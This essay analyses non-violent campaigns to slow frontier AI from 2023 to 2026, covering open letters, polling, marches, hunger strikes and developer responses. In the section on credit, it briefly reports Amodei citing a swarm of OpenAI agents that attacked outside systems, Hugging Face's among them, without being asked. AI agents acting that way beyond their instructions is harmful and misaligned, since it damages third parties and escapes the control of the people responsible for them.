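# Non-violent campaigns to slow or redirect frontier AI development

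## What it would take for public pressure to slow AI

Citizens, employees and advocacy groups have campaigned to make the companies that build the most capable AI systems build them more slowly or for different purposes. They have tried open letters, marches, hunger strikes, briefings for lawmakers, resignations, boycotts and local votes against data centres, and a few have chosen to live with little technology. Some expect systems that nobody will be able to control, some object to weapons work or lost jobs, and some don't want a data centre that uses as much power as a small city near their homes.

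### What building a frontier model takes

Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose models and the development of their successors. These models learn patterns from very large datasets, which lets them handle many kinds of task, from writing software to summarising contracts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of over 100 independent experts, describes how developers build them. They collect and clean data, then pre-train the model by running the data through it for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model with examples and with rewards for good answers. They then connect it to other software, release it and continue to update it.

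Because the frontier keeps advancing, a law that regulates frontier models needs a fixed threshold. California's Senate Bill 53 (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in the AGORA policy archive) covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state, but the act does not limit how fast any developer may advance AI.

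A developer needs researchers, compute (the chips, and the time spent running them), data centres, money and permission, and outsiders can put pressure on any of these. Few people know how to do the research, and few companies have the chips. The research group Epoch AI counted five labs at the frontier of AI compute in late 2025. One of them, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. The chips sit in data centres, and the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI estimates that a typical data centre costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for hardware.

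Sales did not cover bills of this size in 2025. According to press reports analysed by Epoch AI, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, projected $4.5 billion of revenue for that year and a loss of $5.2 billion before tax and depreciation, so it needed investors willing to wait for a return. Builders need permits for a site, but the United States requires no licence to train the model itself.

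### Who sets the speed

The executives of the few frontier AI companies decide how fast to go, and they watch each other. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes each company and each country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that there is a race and blames commercial incentives for it, but objects to letting the companies in the race write the rules. Karpf thinks Anthropic is winning, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026.

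Governments could overrule the companies, but Washington has so far declined to. A June 2026 order on frontier models made cooperation voluntary. Fortune (2026) reported that President Trump had cancelled an earlier signing because he disliked the text and did not want to hinder the American lead over China. Developers met officials at the White House in August, which led to another voluntary framework (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). On 29 September, six companies signed a two-page accord with Trump, promising internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee all three. The accord creates no new legal requirements (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the day's terms as pressing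 ahead, sounding optimistic and self-policing.

According to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Xi Jinping was no more enthusiastic and dismissed Amodei's call as a "Cold War playbook".

### What campaigners ask for

Campaigns to slow AI try to delay more capable models, while campaigns to redirect it oppose a particular use, such as weapons, or try to shift effort to something else, such as medicine. A campaign to redirect AI can succeed completely without delaying the next model. For example, a company that drops a military contract may well move the same researchers to its next general model.

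The mildest demand to slow AI is pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities improve without stopping development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He says one company can let evaluators in by itself, but industry-wide limits need several companies to coordinate, with some government help because parts of that coordination are legally awkward. Worldwide limits, he adds, need agreements with authoritarian states.

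A conditional pause goes further. A developer promises to stop training more capable models if every other major developer credibly does the same. The developer doesn't have to change anything until the others agree, so both sincere and insincere companies can easily make the promise. An unconditional pause halts the training of more capable models for a limited time. A freeze has no end date, and developers keep the models they have but build nothing stronger until someone lifts it. A ban is a legal prohibition, usually on a type of system such as superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at nearly all mental tasks.

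This order assumes that each demand is fully met. In practice, a strictly enforced pacing law would slow AI more than a conditional pause whose condition is never met. The signatories of the July statement made a weaker request than any of these. They asked the US government to support work on the tools for pacing, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi attributes the statement's wide support partly to this distinction, since people could sign without believing it was time to slow down.

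Anyone who asks for a pause has to say what should stop. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, but only about $500 million on the final training runs of released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data generation and basic research. A rule that stopped only the big final runs would leave about nine-tenths of that computing untouched, including the experiments a company uses to learn what to train next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers now get more of their gains from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when people use them, so the problem has probably got worse since 2024.

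In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects anything stronger than pacing. He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he thinks careful builders can make it safe. He has a commercial interest in AI, but the strength of his first reason doesn't depend on who gives it. People who want a pause need to address whether authoritarian states would stop too.

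### Five routes to a developer

Non-violent action is pressure without physical harm or threats. The usual classification comes from the American political scientist Gene Sharp, whose 1973 book catalogued 198 methods. *Browse Methods* (Lakey, 2011), written for a database of historical campaigns, explains Sharp's three classes. Protest and persuasion includes marches and picketing, and the Albert Einstein Institution's *198 Methods of Nonviolent Action* also lists signed statements, mass petitions and group lobbying in this class. Non-cooperation means refusing to take part, through boycotts, strikes or withdrawal from a social system. Intervention means getting in the way, through sit-ins, obstruction or occupation.

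Lakey adds that non-cooperation and intervention can coerce opponents by making it impossible for them to carry out a policy. Protest tends to be less confrontational and works mostly by changing what people want to do. Sharp admitted that the boundaries between these categories are loose, and one reviewer complained that his definition of violence left out wrecking machinery, which most people would count as violence.

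Sharp classifies tactics by what protesters do. For AI, it helps to classify them by how the pressure reaches a developer.

Public pressure can persuade a developer's executives to change course. Letters, marches and hunger strikes mostly aim to do this. An executive may come to agree with the campaign, which Sharp called conversion, or may still disagree but decide that giving ground is easier than fighting on, which Sharp called accommodation. This approach is limited because a convinced executive still has unconvinced rivals.

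Employees and customers can also withdraw their labour or custom, as Google staff did over Project Maven, a military contract. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a milder form of this pressure. He asks recruits who join because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies soon take more interest in the practice. He is describing his own company's good influence, so his account deserves some scepticism, though the mechanism is plausible where skilled people are scarce. But researchers who leave one lab can join another, and customers can switch to another chatbot.

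Changing the law is harder than persuading a single company, but a law also binds competitors who were never persuaded. Briefings of lawmakers and many marches aim to do this. A country's law doesn't bind developers abroad, which is why the argument that China would pull ahead comes up so often. A law can also impose requirements other than a slower pace, as California's SB 53 does with its safety disclosure rules.

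A campaign can block a physical input instead. Data centres are the obvious target because they need land, power and permits, and their neighbours can vote. Protesters can sit down at the gate, or a council can refuse the permit, but the builder may then go to the next county. Epoch AI thinks that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, which weakens this approach further. A leading lab that loses a site might outbid less wealthy users for chips elsewhere, leaving them with less compute.

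The last route is to leave and build a way of life with less technology, without asking developers for anything. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied 43 cases in which people challenged an AI system. They included only cases with concrete demands on an identifiable party, so leaving would not qualify. It takes a few users away from the companies, and any other effects are on the lives of the people who leave.

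### A ladder of outcomes

A campaign's results differ in how close they are to its goal. The furthest is attention, meaning press coverage and turnout. Next come the opinions of voters, staff or lawmakers, then a promise from a company or a government, then a rule that somebody can enforce, such as a statute or a refused permit. The closest is a measured change in pace, with more capable models arriving later than they otherwise would have.

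Campaigns do not have to climb the rungs in order. A council can refuse a permit before most of the country has an opinion about data centres. Reaching a high rung also does not guarantee reaching the top one. The September accord is a promise about controls and audits, and SB 53 is a binding rule about paperwork and reporting. Either might make AI safer, but a company could comply with both without slowing AI development.

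In the 43 cases Pi and colleagues studied, success was often partial, reversible or limited in scope. Institutions could respond to a challenge by making a strategic concession or playing for time, so the researchers advise campaigners to treat implementation as a separate stage that needs its own pressure. Their examples include the algorithm that graded UK school-leavers in place of exams, which students forced the government to withdraw. Those students could point to specific people hurt by their grades. Pi and colleagues list the tangibility of harm among the factors that shape outcomes, and campaigners trying to slow frontier AI probably have a harder job because they are mostly warning about harm that has not happened yet.

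### Who gets the credit

If a developer slows down after a protest, the protest may have had little to do with it. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) reviewed why organisations abandon AI systems and sorted the reasons into six groups: ethical concerns; feedback from employees, users or activists; technical trouble in development; internal politics and priorities; lack of resources; and legal worries. Protest belongs mainly to the second group. The study covers AI projects of every kind and includes little about frontier models in particular, but a frontier lab can also run short of chips or change its strategy, and a company delayed for such reasons has some motive to present the delay as caution.

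In a September essay, after more than three years of campaigning, Amodei, the head of a leading developer, said that the industry must slow. He said this was because AI had begun to speed up the building of AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems, including Hugging Face's, without anyone asking them to. He did not credit the campaigners, and he wrote that the idea of pausing had made little sense in 2023. A campaigner could reply that years of warnings taught people how to interpret such an incident. That may be right, but the essay isn't enough evidence to tell.

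Estimates of how much a campaign slowed AI should account for the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the campaign, and displacement, which is activity that the campaign blocks in one place but that continues in another. Suppose four developers each do 10 units of work a month, or 240 in total over six months, and one of them pauses for all six months after protests. The pause reduces the total by 60 units only if that developer would otherwise have kept working at the same rate and none of its work moves to the others.

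| Case | Pausing developer | Three rivals together | Whole field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pauses | 60 | 180 | 240 |
| One pauses for six months, and none of its work moves | 0 | 180 | 180 |
| One pauses for six months, and half its work moves to rivals | 0 | 210 | 210 |
| No campaign, but a late data centre idles the same developer for four months, and half the lost work moves | 20 | 200 | 220 |

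The protesters appear to have removed 60 units, a quarter of the field's work. If half of that work follows customers, staff and rented chips to rivals, the loss is 30 units. If the developer would also have stood idle for four months without the protests, the campaign's effect is the difference between the last two rows, 220 and 210, which is 10 units, or under 5 per cent.

For the protesters, the effect on the frontier can be even worse, because the frontier depends on the best model in the world, not on the total amount of work. In the third row, each rival finishes 70 units in the six months, which is seven months' work, so the best model comes out slightly ahead of schedule. If all four developers stop, none of the 240 units gets done, which is the argument for a conditional pause.

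The example depends heavily on the four developers being equal. Real developers copy each other, and Epoch AI notes that a competitor who learns what works from the frontier could reproduce it for a fraction of the original cost. A pause by the leader would therefore slow the followers too, at least until they ran out of things to copy. Alberto judged in September 2026 that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominated progress at the frontier. If so, a pause by either would slow progress more than its share of the work suggests, and a pause by the fifth-largest lab might have almost no effect.

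## The 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then the strongest model on the market. The Institute is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its founders include Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

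### What the signatories wanted

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a public and verifiable pause by every important developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange the pause quickly.

The pause had to cover every lab because one that stopped alone would lose ground to its rivals. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) speculates that the labs would like a pause themselves but feel pressure to keep going, and argues that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. That may be true, but the letter gave labs no way to find out whether the others would join, so in practice the plan depended on governments.

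The pause also required a definition of "more powerful than GPT-4". The Institute suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a proxy and pausing runs above some threshold. OpenAI had not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4, so outsiders couldn't have said exactly what threshold matched it.

The letter was also partly an attempt to redirect AI development. The signatories said they didn't want to stop AI development in general. They wanted labs to spend the six months writing shared safety rules, with outside experts auditing compliance, and to shift their research towards making existing systems more accurate, transparent and trustworthy. They asked governments for new regulators, tracking of large pools of compute, watermarks on synthetic media, and liability for harm caused by AI.

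The Institute cited as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted recombinant DNA experiments agreed on rules for resuming them. The comparison is a bit generous, since most of the scientists who stopped in the 1970s were academics with no product to sell.

### Who signed

Staff at the Institute wrote the letter, consulting heads of AI-focused charities and experts including Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook. The other signatories, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, saw it only when asked to sign.

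Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatures on 29 March. Two days later the Institute claimed that over 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed. By September the total had passed 30,000, and the counter has since reached 31,810, so nearly all the signatures came in the first six months.

Some of the early signatures were fake. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* repeats a report that they included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Xi Jinping. The Institute blamed people who had obtained the letter before its planned release, tightened its checks, and vouched for the names at the top of the list.

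### What the developers did

None of the main developers paused. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. So for at least part of the six months, the company the letter most obviously affected was, for its own reasons, not doing what the signatories wanted it to stop. It kept developing GPT-4, and it released GPT-5 in August 2025.

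Google said in May 2023 that it was already training Gemini, its next model. No developer released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 before the six months ended on 22 September, but that does not show that developers paused, because models take months to train and test.

Some signatories were building AI themselves. Emad Mostaque signed as head of Stability AI, which released its first language models in April. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, in July, less than four months after signing. Neither company had a model stronger than GPT-4 in this period, so neither broke the terms of the letter.

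Investors also kept funding AI companies. In August, DailyAI's *The public would prefer slower AI development, poll reveals* (2023) described investors backing the start-ups Anthropic and Inflection, while Meta gave its models away. A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, conceded on the Institute's behalf that the companies had not paused: "If anything they have sped up."

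### What the public thought

The public was more sympathetic than the companies. Shortly after the letter came out, YouGov, a polling firm, asked 20,810 American adults about a six-month pause, and 69 per cent supported it. The question mentioned the technology leaders who had signed and their fears, but no opponents. To test whether the wording had affected the answers, YouGov ran a second poll on 7–11 April and randomly assigned each of 1,000 adult citizens to one of three wordings. Later that month, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, ran its own version with 2,444 adults from an online pool and adjusted the results to match the population.

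| Poll | What the question mentioned | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, first poll | The signatories and their fears | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, second poll | Neither side's arguments | 57% | 22% |
| YouGov, second poll | The signatories and their fears (same words as the first poll) | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, second poll | The signatories and their critics | 60% | 20% |
| Rethink Priorities | "Some" technology leaders in favour, others against | 51% | 25% |

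The three wordings in the second poll average about 59 per cent. Only about 330 people answered each one, which gives a margin of error of at least five points either way, so the differences between them mean very little. The one wording used in both polls got 69 per cent in the first and 61 in the second, a wider gap than any between the wordings. YouGov ran the second poll some days later, changed the earlier questions in the survey, and sampled citizens instead of all adults, any of which might explain the drop.

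I trust the direction of these results much more than the exact figures, because more Americans favoured a pause than opposed one however the pollsters asked. But the pollsters asked about a pause on "some kinds of AI development" without mentioning any downsides, who would enforce it, or whether other countries would go along.

Rethink Priorities warned that many answers might be pseudo-opinions, made up on the spot by people who had never considered the subject. It also found that 72 per cent worried about AI little or not at all in daily life, and that 48 per cent expected it to do more good than harm, while 31 per cent expected more harm than good. A politician could reasonably conclude from these numbers that voters would accept a pause but wouldn't punish anyone for failing to deliver it.

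### The case against the letter

Some of the letter's angriest critics were researchers it cited. Its first footnote lists a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the four agreed with several of the recommendations, including watermarking, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they attribute the harms of AI to the people and corporations that deploy it, and ask regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

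Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* lists the harms this camp has in mind: wrongful arrests, wider surveillance, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing and criminal justice. AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* is closer to the signatories' view. It accepts that misinformation, lost jobs and safety are real risks, but not in the way the letter implied.

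The Institute replied that it also cared about present harms and had supported the EU's AI Act and other measures against them. The two sides wanted many of the same laws. The critics mostly objected to where the letter directed attention, since a legislator who spends a hearing on runaway AI has less time for faulty face recognition. I haven't seen evidence that settles whether the letter drew attention away from present harms or brought more to them.

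Another objection was that the pause would help some companies. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, a blog post on spinellis.gr, argues that setting the limit at GPT-4 would stop only OpenAI, while its competitors, several of which employed signatories, could use the time to catch up. PC Gamer notes that the Musk Foundation was the Institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million.

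The Institute replied that six months is not long enough to catch up, but it was answering a question about other countries. The reply is weaker against the blogger's point, because the letter's terms let a competitor train up to GPT-4's level while OpenAI paused. A pause that everyone obeyed would therefore have shrunk OpenAI's lead. Competitors stood to gain from this, but that is little evidence of why people signed. Bengio and Russell, who advised on the text, were university professors. The Institute also says that signatories outside the drafting group had no hand in the letter, which would include Musk, but we have only its word for that.

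Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, criticized the letter because he thought six months was far too short. He wanted a pause with no end date.

### One sentence, and what governments did next

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, which almost anyone worried about AI could sign. The statement is a single sentence that places the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, and it commits signatories to no action. Altman signed it, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, none of whom had signed the pause letter. The Center's list of names gives no total, but Gizmodo counted over 350 signatories that year and called them "a bunch of millionaires wringing their hands".

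Politicians had already begun to talk about extinction when the statement came out. That day, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan noted in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that Downing Street had invoked the risk and that a White House strategy document mentioned it. They thought the greater danger came from the people who control the technology. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared the statement and said the government was looking at the matter very carefully.

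In November Britain held the first global summit on AI safety, where 28 countries signed a declaration promising to cooperate. President Biden had just ordered developers of powerful models to share their safety test results with the government, and in March 2024 the European Parliament passed the AI Act. Aguirre lists all three among the developments in the year after the letter.

The letter deserves only part of the credit, and it is hard to say how much. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the letter, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 were alarming and exciting governments without help from campaigners. The letter and the statement also came so close together that their effects are hard to separate. None of the three measures limited how fast a company could train its next model, and Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

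The letter easily reached the first rung on the ladder of outcomes, attention. It may have moved public opinion, but YouGov first asked about a pause after the letter was out, so there is no earlier figure to compare. No developer promised to pause. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, said there had been plenty of talk and photo opportunities but no new laws.

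Tegmark was happier, and counted the Senate hearings that followed the letter as a success. Tegmark told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that an immediate pause had never seemed likely and that the aim was to make people feel safe asking whether to slow down. The letter did call for an immediate pause, but the Institute had written within a week of publishing it that the letter could help channel political will, so Tegmark wasn't inventing the more modest aim after the call for a pause failed.

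### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute followed the 2023 letter with a shorter text and a stronger demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. Russell, who signed both texts, wrote that the new one was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures, according to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*.

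The prohibition on superintelligence has no end date, which makes it stricter than the 2023 pause, but it would probably take effect later because the 2023 letter set its limit at an existing model. Under the prohibition, a developer could keep training better models and claim that none of them is superintelligence, and people might not agree that the claim was false until quite late. The Institute said at the launch that the signatories were asking for controllable tools in fields such as health and energy, not for AI development to slow down.

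The signatories were a much broader group than in 2023. Bengio and his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton signed, along with Prince Harry, the Trump ally Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The Future of Life Institute reported more than 15,000 signatures on the first day, and the Center for AI Safety later reported over 50,000. The counter on the statement's site has shown 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, while the Institute's main site shows 134,015. One count may be out of date, or the two may count different things.

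The Institute also commissioned polls. According to The Daily Beast, the Institute's 2025 survey found that 5 per cent of Americans supported unregulated development, while 64 per cent wanted superhuman AI held back. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) reports that 69 per cent of 1,004 likely voters wanted superintelligence prohibited for the time being. The Institute campaigns on this issue, and its questions differ from YouGov's, so these polls don't show that support has grown since 2023.

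Lawmakers have since proposed bills close to the statement's demands. In September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced one in Congress. Neither has become law. That month, world leaders at the UN called for restraint in the race. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the call and asked for practical solutions.

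It is hard to tell whether the statement led to the bills, because a lot happened in between, including the appeal by AI company employees in July 2026. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* describes Representative Yassamin Ansari calling for a pause and a ban on superintelligence. Ansari cited warnings from engineers and scientists inside the AI companies, and Sanders cited Hinton the same week. Hinton had signed the 2025 statement, but he had been warning about AI since long before then.

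## Marches, hunger strikes and walkouts, 2023 to 2026

In the spring of 2023, while people were still signing the pause letter, Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI on the chat platform Discord. The group held its first protest on 23 May outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Volpicelli (2023), in *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels*, counted five people, one with a placard that read "10 percent extinction risk is not acceptable".

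The five people who protested against Microsoft in Brussels couldn't force the company to do anything, and their message was mostly for governments. In its announcement, PauseAI (2023) argued that no company or country would pause first, so governments should hold an international summit. Britain held one six months later, though the Brussels protest can't reasonably be credited for it. PauseAI protested outside the summit even though it had called for one. It then protested outside OpenAI's headquarters in February 2024 and in thirteen countries that May, ahead of a second summit in Seoul.

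In mid-2026, Maxime Fournes, who now runs PauseAI, and a colleague, Matilda da Rui, explained how public pressure is supposed to work in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They describe a member of the European Parliament, Saskia Bricmont, who agreed with them but asked for more public support. They think many politicians are also privately convinced but have no voters asking them to act. They see protests as a way to show politicians that such voters exist. PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 since 2023 and had groups in more than 15 countries. PauseAI US is a separate organisation.

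### Google DeepMind's testing promises

PauseAI's most specific campaign accused Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, of breaking a safety promise when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. Google had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which developers promised to assess the risks of new models before releasing them. About 60 people joined the protest against DeepMind in London on 30 June, according to *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*. In August, PauseAI UK published an open letter to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, which about 60 British politicians signed.

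Time magazine's article about the letter established that DeepMind had not given the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to its next big model, Gemini 3 Pro. PauseAI UK thinks the letter was at least part of the reason.

The letter may have led Google DeepMind to give testers early access. The campaigners made a narrow request that Google had more or less promised to meet already and could meet easily, and outsiders could check whether it did. But the evidence is one model without early access followed by one model with it, and DeepMind might have changed its practice anyway. Even if the letter caused the change, it gave testers earlier access and didn't delay a model.

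### The hunger strikes of September 2025

A month after the letter, a handful of activists began hunger strikes. Guido Reichstadter fasted outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, and Michael Trazzi, a former AI researcher, fasted for a week outside DeepMind's in London. Trazzi explained his choice in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. He had been to a small, brief PauseAI protest and thought a company could easily ignore it. He said the way to pressure a company was "by coming every day, by actually being annoying".

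Trazzi took the idea from Gandhi, who fasted several times during India's independence movement. Climate activists in several countries have also fasted, mostly to put pressure on governments. The AI strikers instead put pressure on the developers. The strikers at DeepMind wanted Hassabis to state publicly that the lab would halt frontier development if the other big developers did the same.

Neither company did what the strikers asked, but the fasts got press coverage. Six months later, Trazzi was leading marches with much the same demand.

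### A promise with a condition

Trazzi's new group, Stop the AI Race, wanted the chief executive of every major lab to commit publicly to pausing frontier development "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same". The condition addresses the companies' usual excuse that rivals would not stop.

Two labs could both make the promise demanded of them and carry on without breaking it, because each has to stop only once the other does. For the promises to lead to a pause, somebody has to name a date and give each lab a way to check on the others. Because the promise depends on "every other major lab in the world", a single refusal, from a Chinese lab for instance, also releases everyone else.

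The promise might show governments that the companies wouldn't fight a treaty, and it is easy to explain. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, praised it as an actual objective that the companies could conceivably meet, and would have stayed home if the march had been about AI being bad in general.

PauseAI UK made a similar demand on 28 February 2026, when it marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. According to PauseAI (2026), the marchers wanted chief executives to support a pause publicly, as a step towards binding international rules. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* reported that PauseAI UK organised the march with Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns mainly about the harm AI already does.

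Stop the AI Race held its first march on 21 March in San Francisco, past Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* described the crowd as "mostly men, very earnest, and nearly all white", and one sign read "May your GPUs chip and shatter". On 11 July the group marched again, to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Financial Express (2026) reported that the crowd included AI workers and students, and that some marchers complained about rents, job cuts and the environment as well as extinction. On 17 September the group rallied outside Dreamforce, a big software conference in the city (Torrez 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*).

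Irreplaceable, a non-profit launched in August by climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders, organised the most widespread action, a national walkout on 20 October to demand a freeze on AI development. Activists rallied in 50 American cities and college campuses, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026).

On 14 November, Stop the AI Race held rallies in about 20 cities, including Paris, Montreal and Berlin. By then it had changed its demand. La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* describes marchers calling on Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who were about to meet in Shenzhen, to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence. The Paris march went from the American embassy to the Chinese one, according to L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA*. Enikos' *Stop The AI Race* reports that Zack Davis,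 a former software engineer at the San Francisco rally, said the usual worry about rivals applies to countries as well as companies.

Five days later, protesters gathered in New York and San Francisco as Anthropic's shares began trading. El Badil's *احتجاجات في نيويورك وسان فرانسيسكو تزامناً مع طرح أنثروبيك المالي الضخم* (2026) reported several arrests in New York.

### How many people came

Organisers and reporters counted some of these crowds differently, and for several events only one count is available.

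| Date | Event | Organisers' count | Other counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2023 | PauseAI at Microsoft, Brussels | – | 5 (Volpicelli) |
| 30 June 2025 | PauseAI against DeepMind, London | – | About 60 (*Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*); a few dozen (Transformer) |
| 28 February 2026 | PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug, London | More than 300 (PauseAI); 500 over the whole day (Pull the Plug) | 300 at the peak (Transformer) |
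| 21 March 2026 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | Nearly 200 (Trazzi) | Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred (Transformer) |
| 11 July 2026 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | – | About 400 (Financial Express); low hundreds (Sloan) |
| 17 September 2026 | Stop the AI Race at Dreamforce, San Francisco | – | About two dozen (Torrez) |
| 20 October 2026 | Freeze AI walkout, 50 US cities and campuses | – | About two dozen outside OpenAI in San Francisco (KQED) |
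| 14 November 2026 | Stop the AI Race, about 20 cities | About 100 in Paris (Pause IA) | About 150 in San Francisco (La Nación) |
| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic's stock-market debut | – | About 30 in New York and three times as many in San Francisco (El Badil) |

The London figures differ because Pull the Plug's 500 includes people who came only to the discussion afterwards. For July, "about 400" and "low hundreds" could describe the same crowd, though "low hundreds" sounds more like 200 to me. Nobody seems to have added up the turnout for the October walkout, which took place in 50 places, so it could have been anywhere from several hundred people to many thousands.

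PauseAI UK says that attendance at its protests has doubled very roughly every seven months, and treats this as evidence that a large movement is possible. The doubling time is the number of months between two protests divided by the number of times attendance doubled between them.

| From | To | Months | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brussels 2023 (5) | London, June 2025 (60) | 25 | 12 times | 7.0 months |
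| London, June 2025 (60) | London, February 2026 (300) | 8 | 5 times | 3.4 months |
| London, June 2025 (60) | PauseAI's half of the February march (150) | 8 | 2.5 times | 6.0 months |
| San Francisco, March 2026 (200) | San Francisco, November 2026 (150) | 8 | Shrank by a quarter | – |

The claim holds up pretty well up to February 2026. The February march looks like a jump in growth, but PauseAI UK says its supporters and Pull the Plug's turned out in equal numbers, and counting only PauseAI's half brings the growth back to about the rate PauseAI claims. However, the first row compares Brussels with London, and the June 2025 crowd included volunteers from other countries who were in London for PauseAI's training conference. You can also fit an exponential curve to almost any three rising numbers.

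Marches in San Francisco did not grow at that rate. The 200 marchers in March should have become about 430 by mid-November, but 150 came. A different group ran those marches, and in November it spread its supporters over some 20 cities, so the shortfall doesn't refute a claim about Britain. Another London march would be a better test. PauseAI UK planned one at least twice as big as February's, and it needed about 600 people by the end of September 2026 to stay on its trend.

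PauseAI UK imagines a million people marching on Westminster after an AI catastrophe. Even if attendance doubled every seven months from 300, it would not reach a million until around the end of 2032, so the scenario depends on the catastrophe to raise turnout faster.

### What the companies did

None of the companies had directly answered Stop the AI Race by July, according to Financial Express. Hassabis had come closest to agreeing in an interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang in Davos on 20 January, before any of the 2026 marches. Chang asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause too, and he said, "I think so." Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026) summarises the interview.

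The marchers have emphasized those three words. PauseAI's press release for the London march said that Hassabis would support a pause in principle. That is a fair reading, but he was answering a hypothetical question in which everybody else had already agreed, which is the hard part. In the same interview he called international cooperation "a little bit tricky at the moment". The hunger strikers had asked him for almost exactly this statement four months earlier. They may have influenced Chang's question, but there's no evidence that they did.

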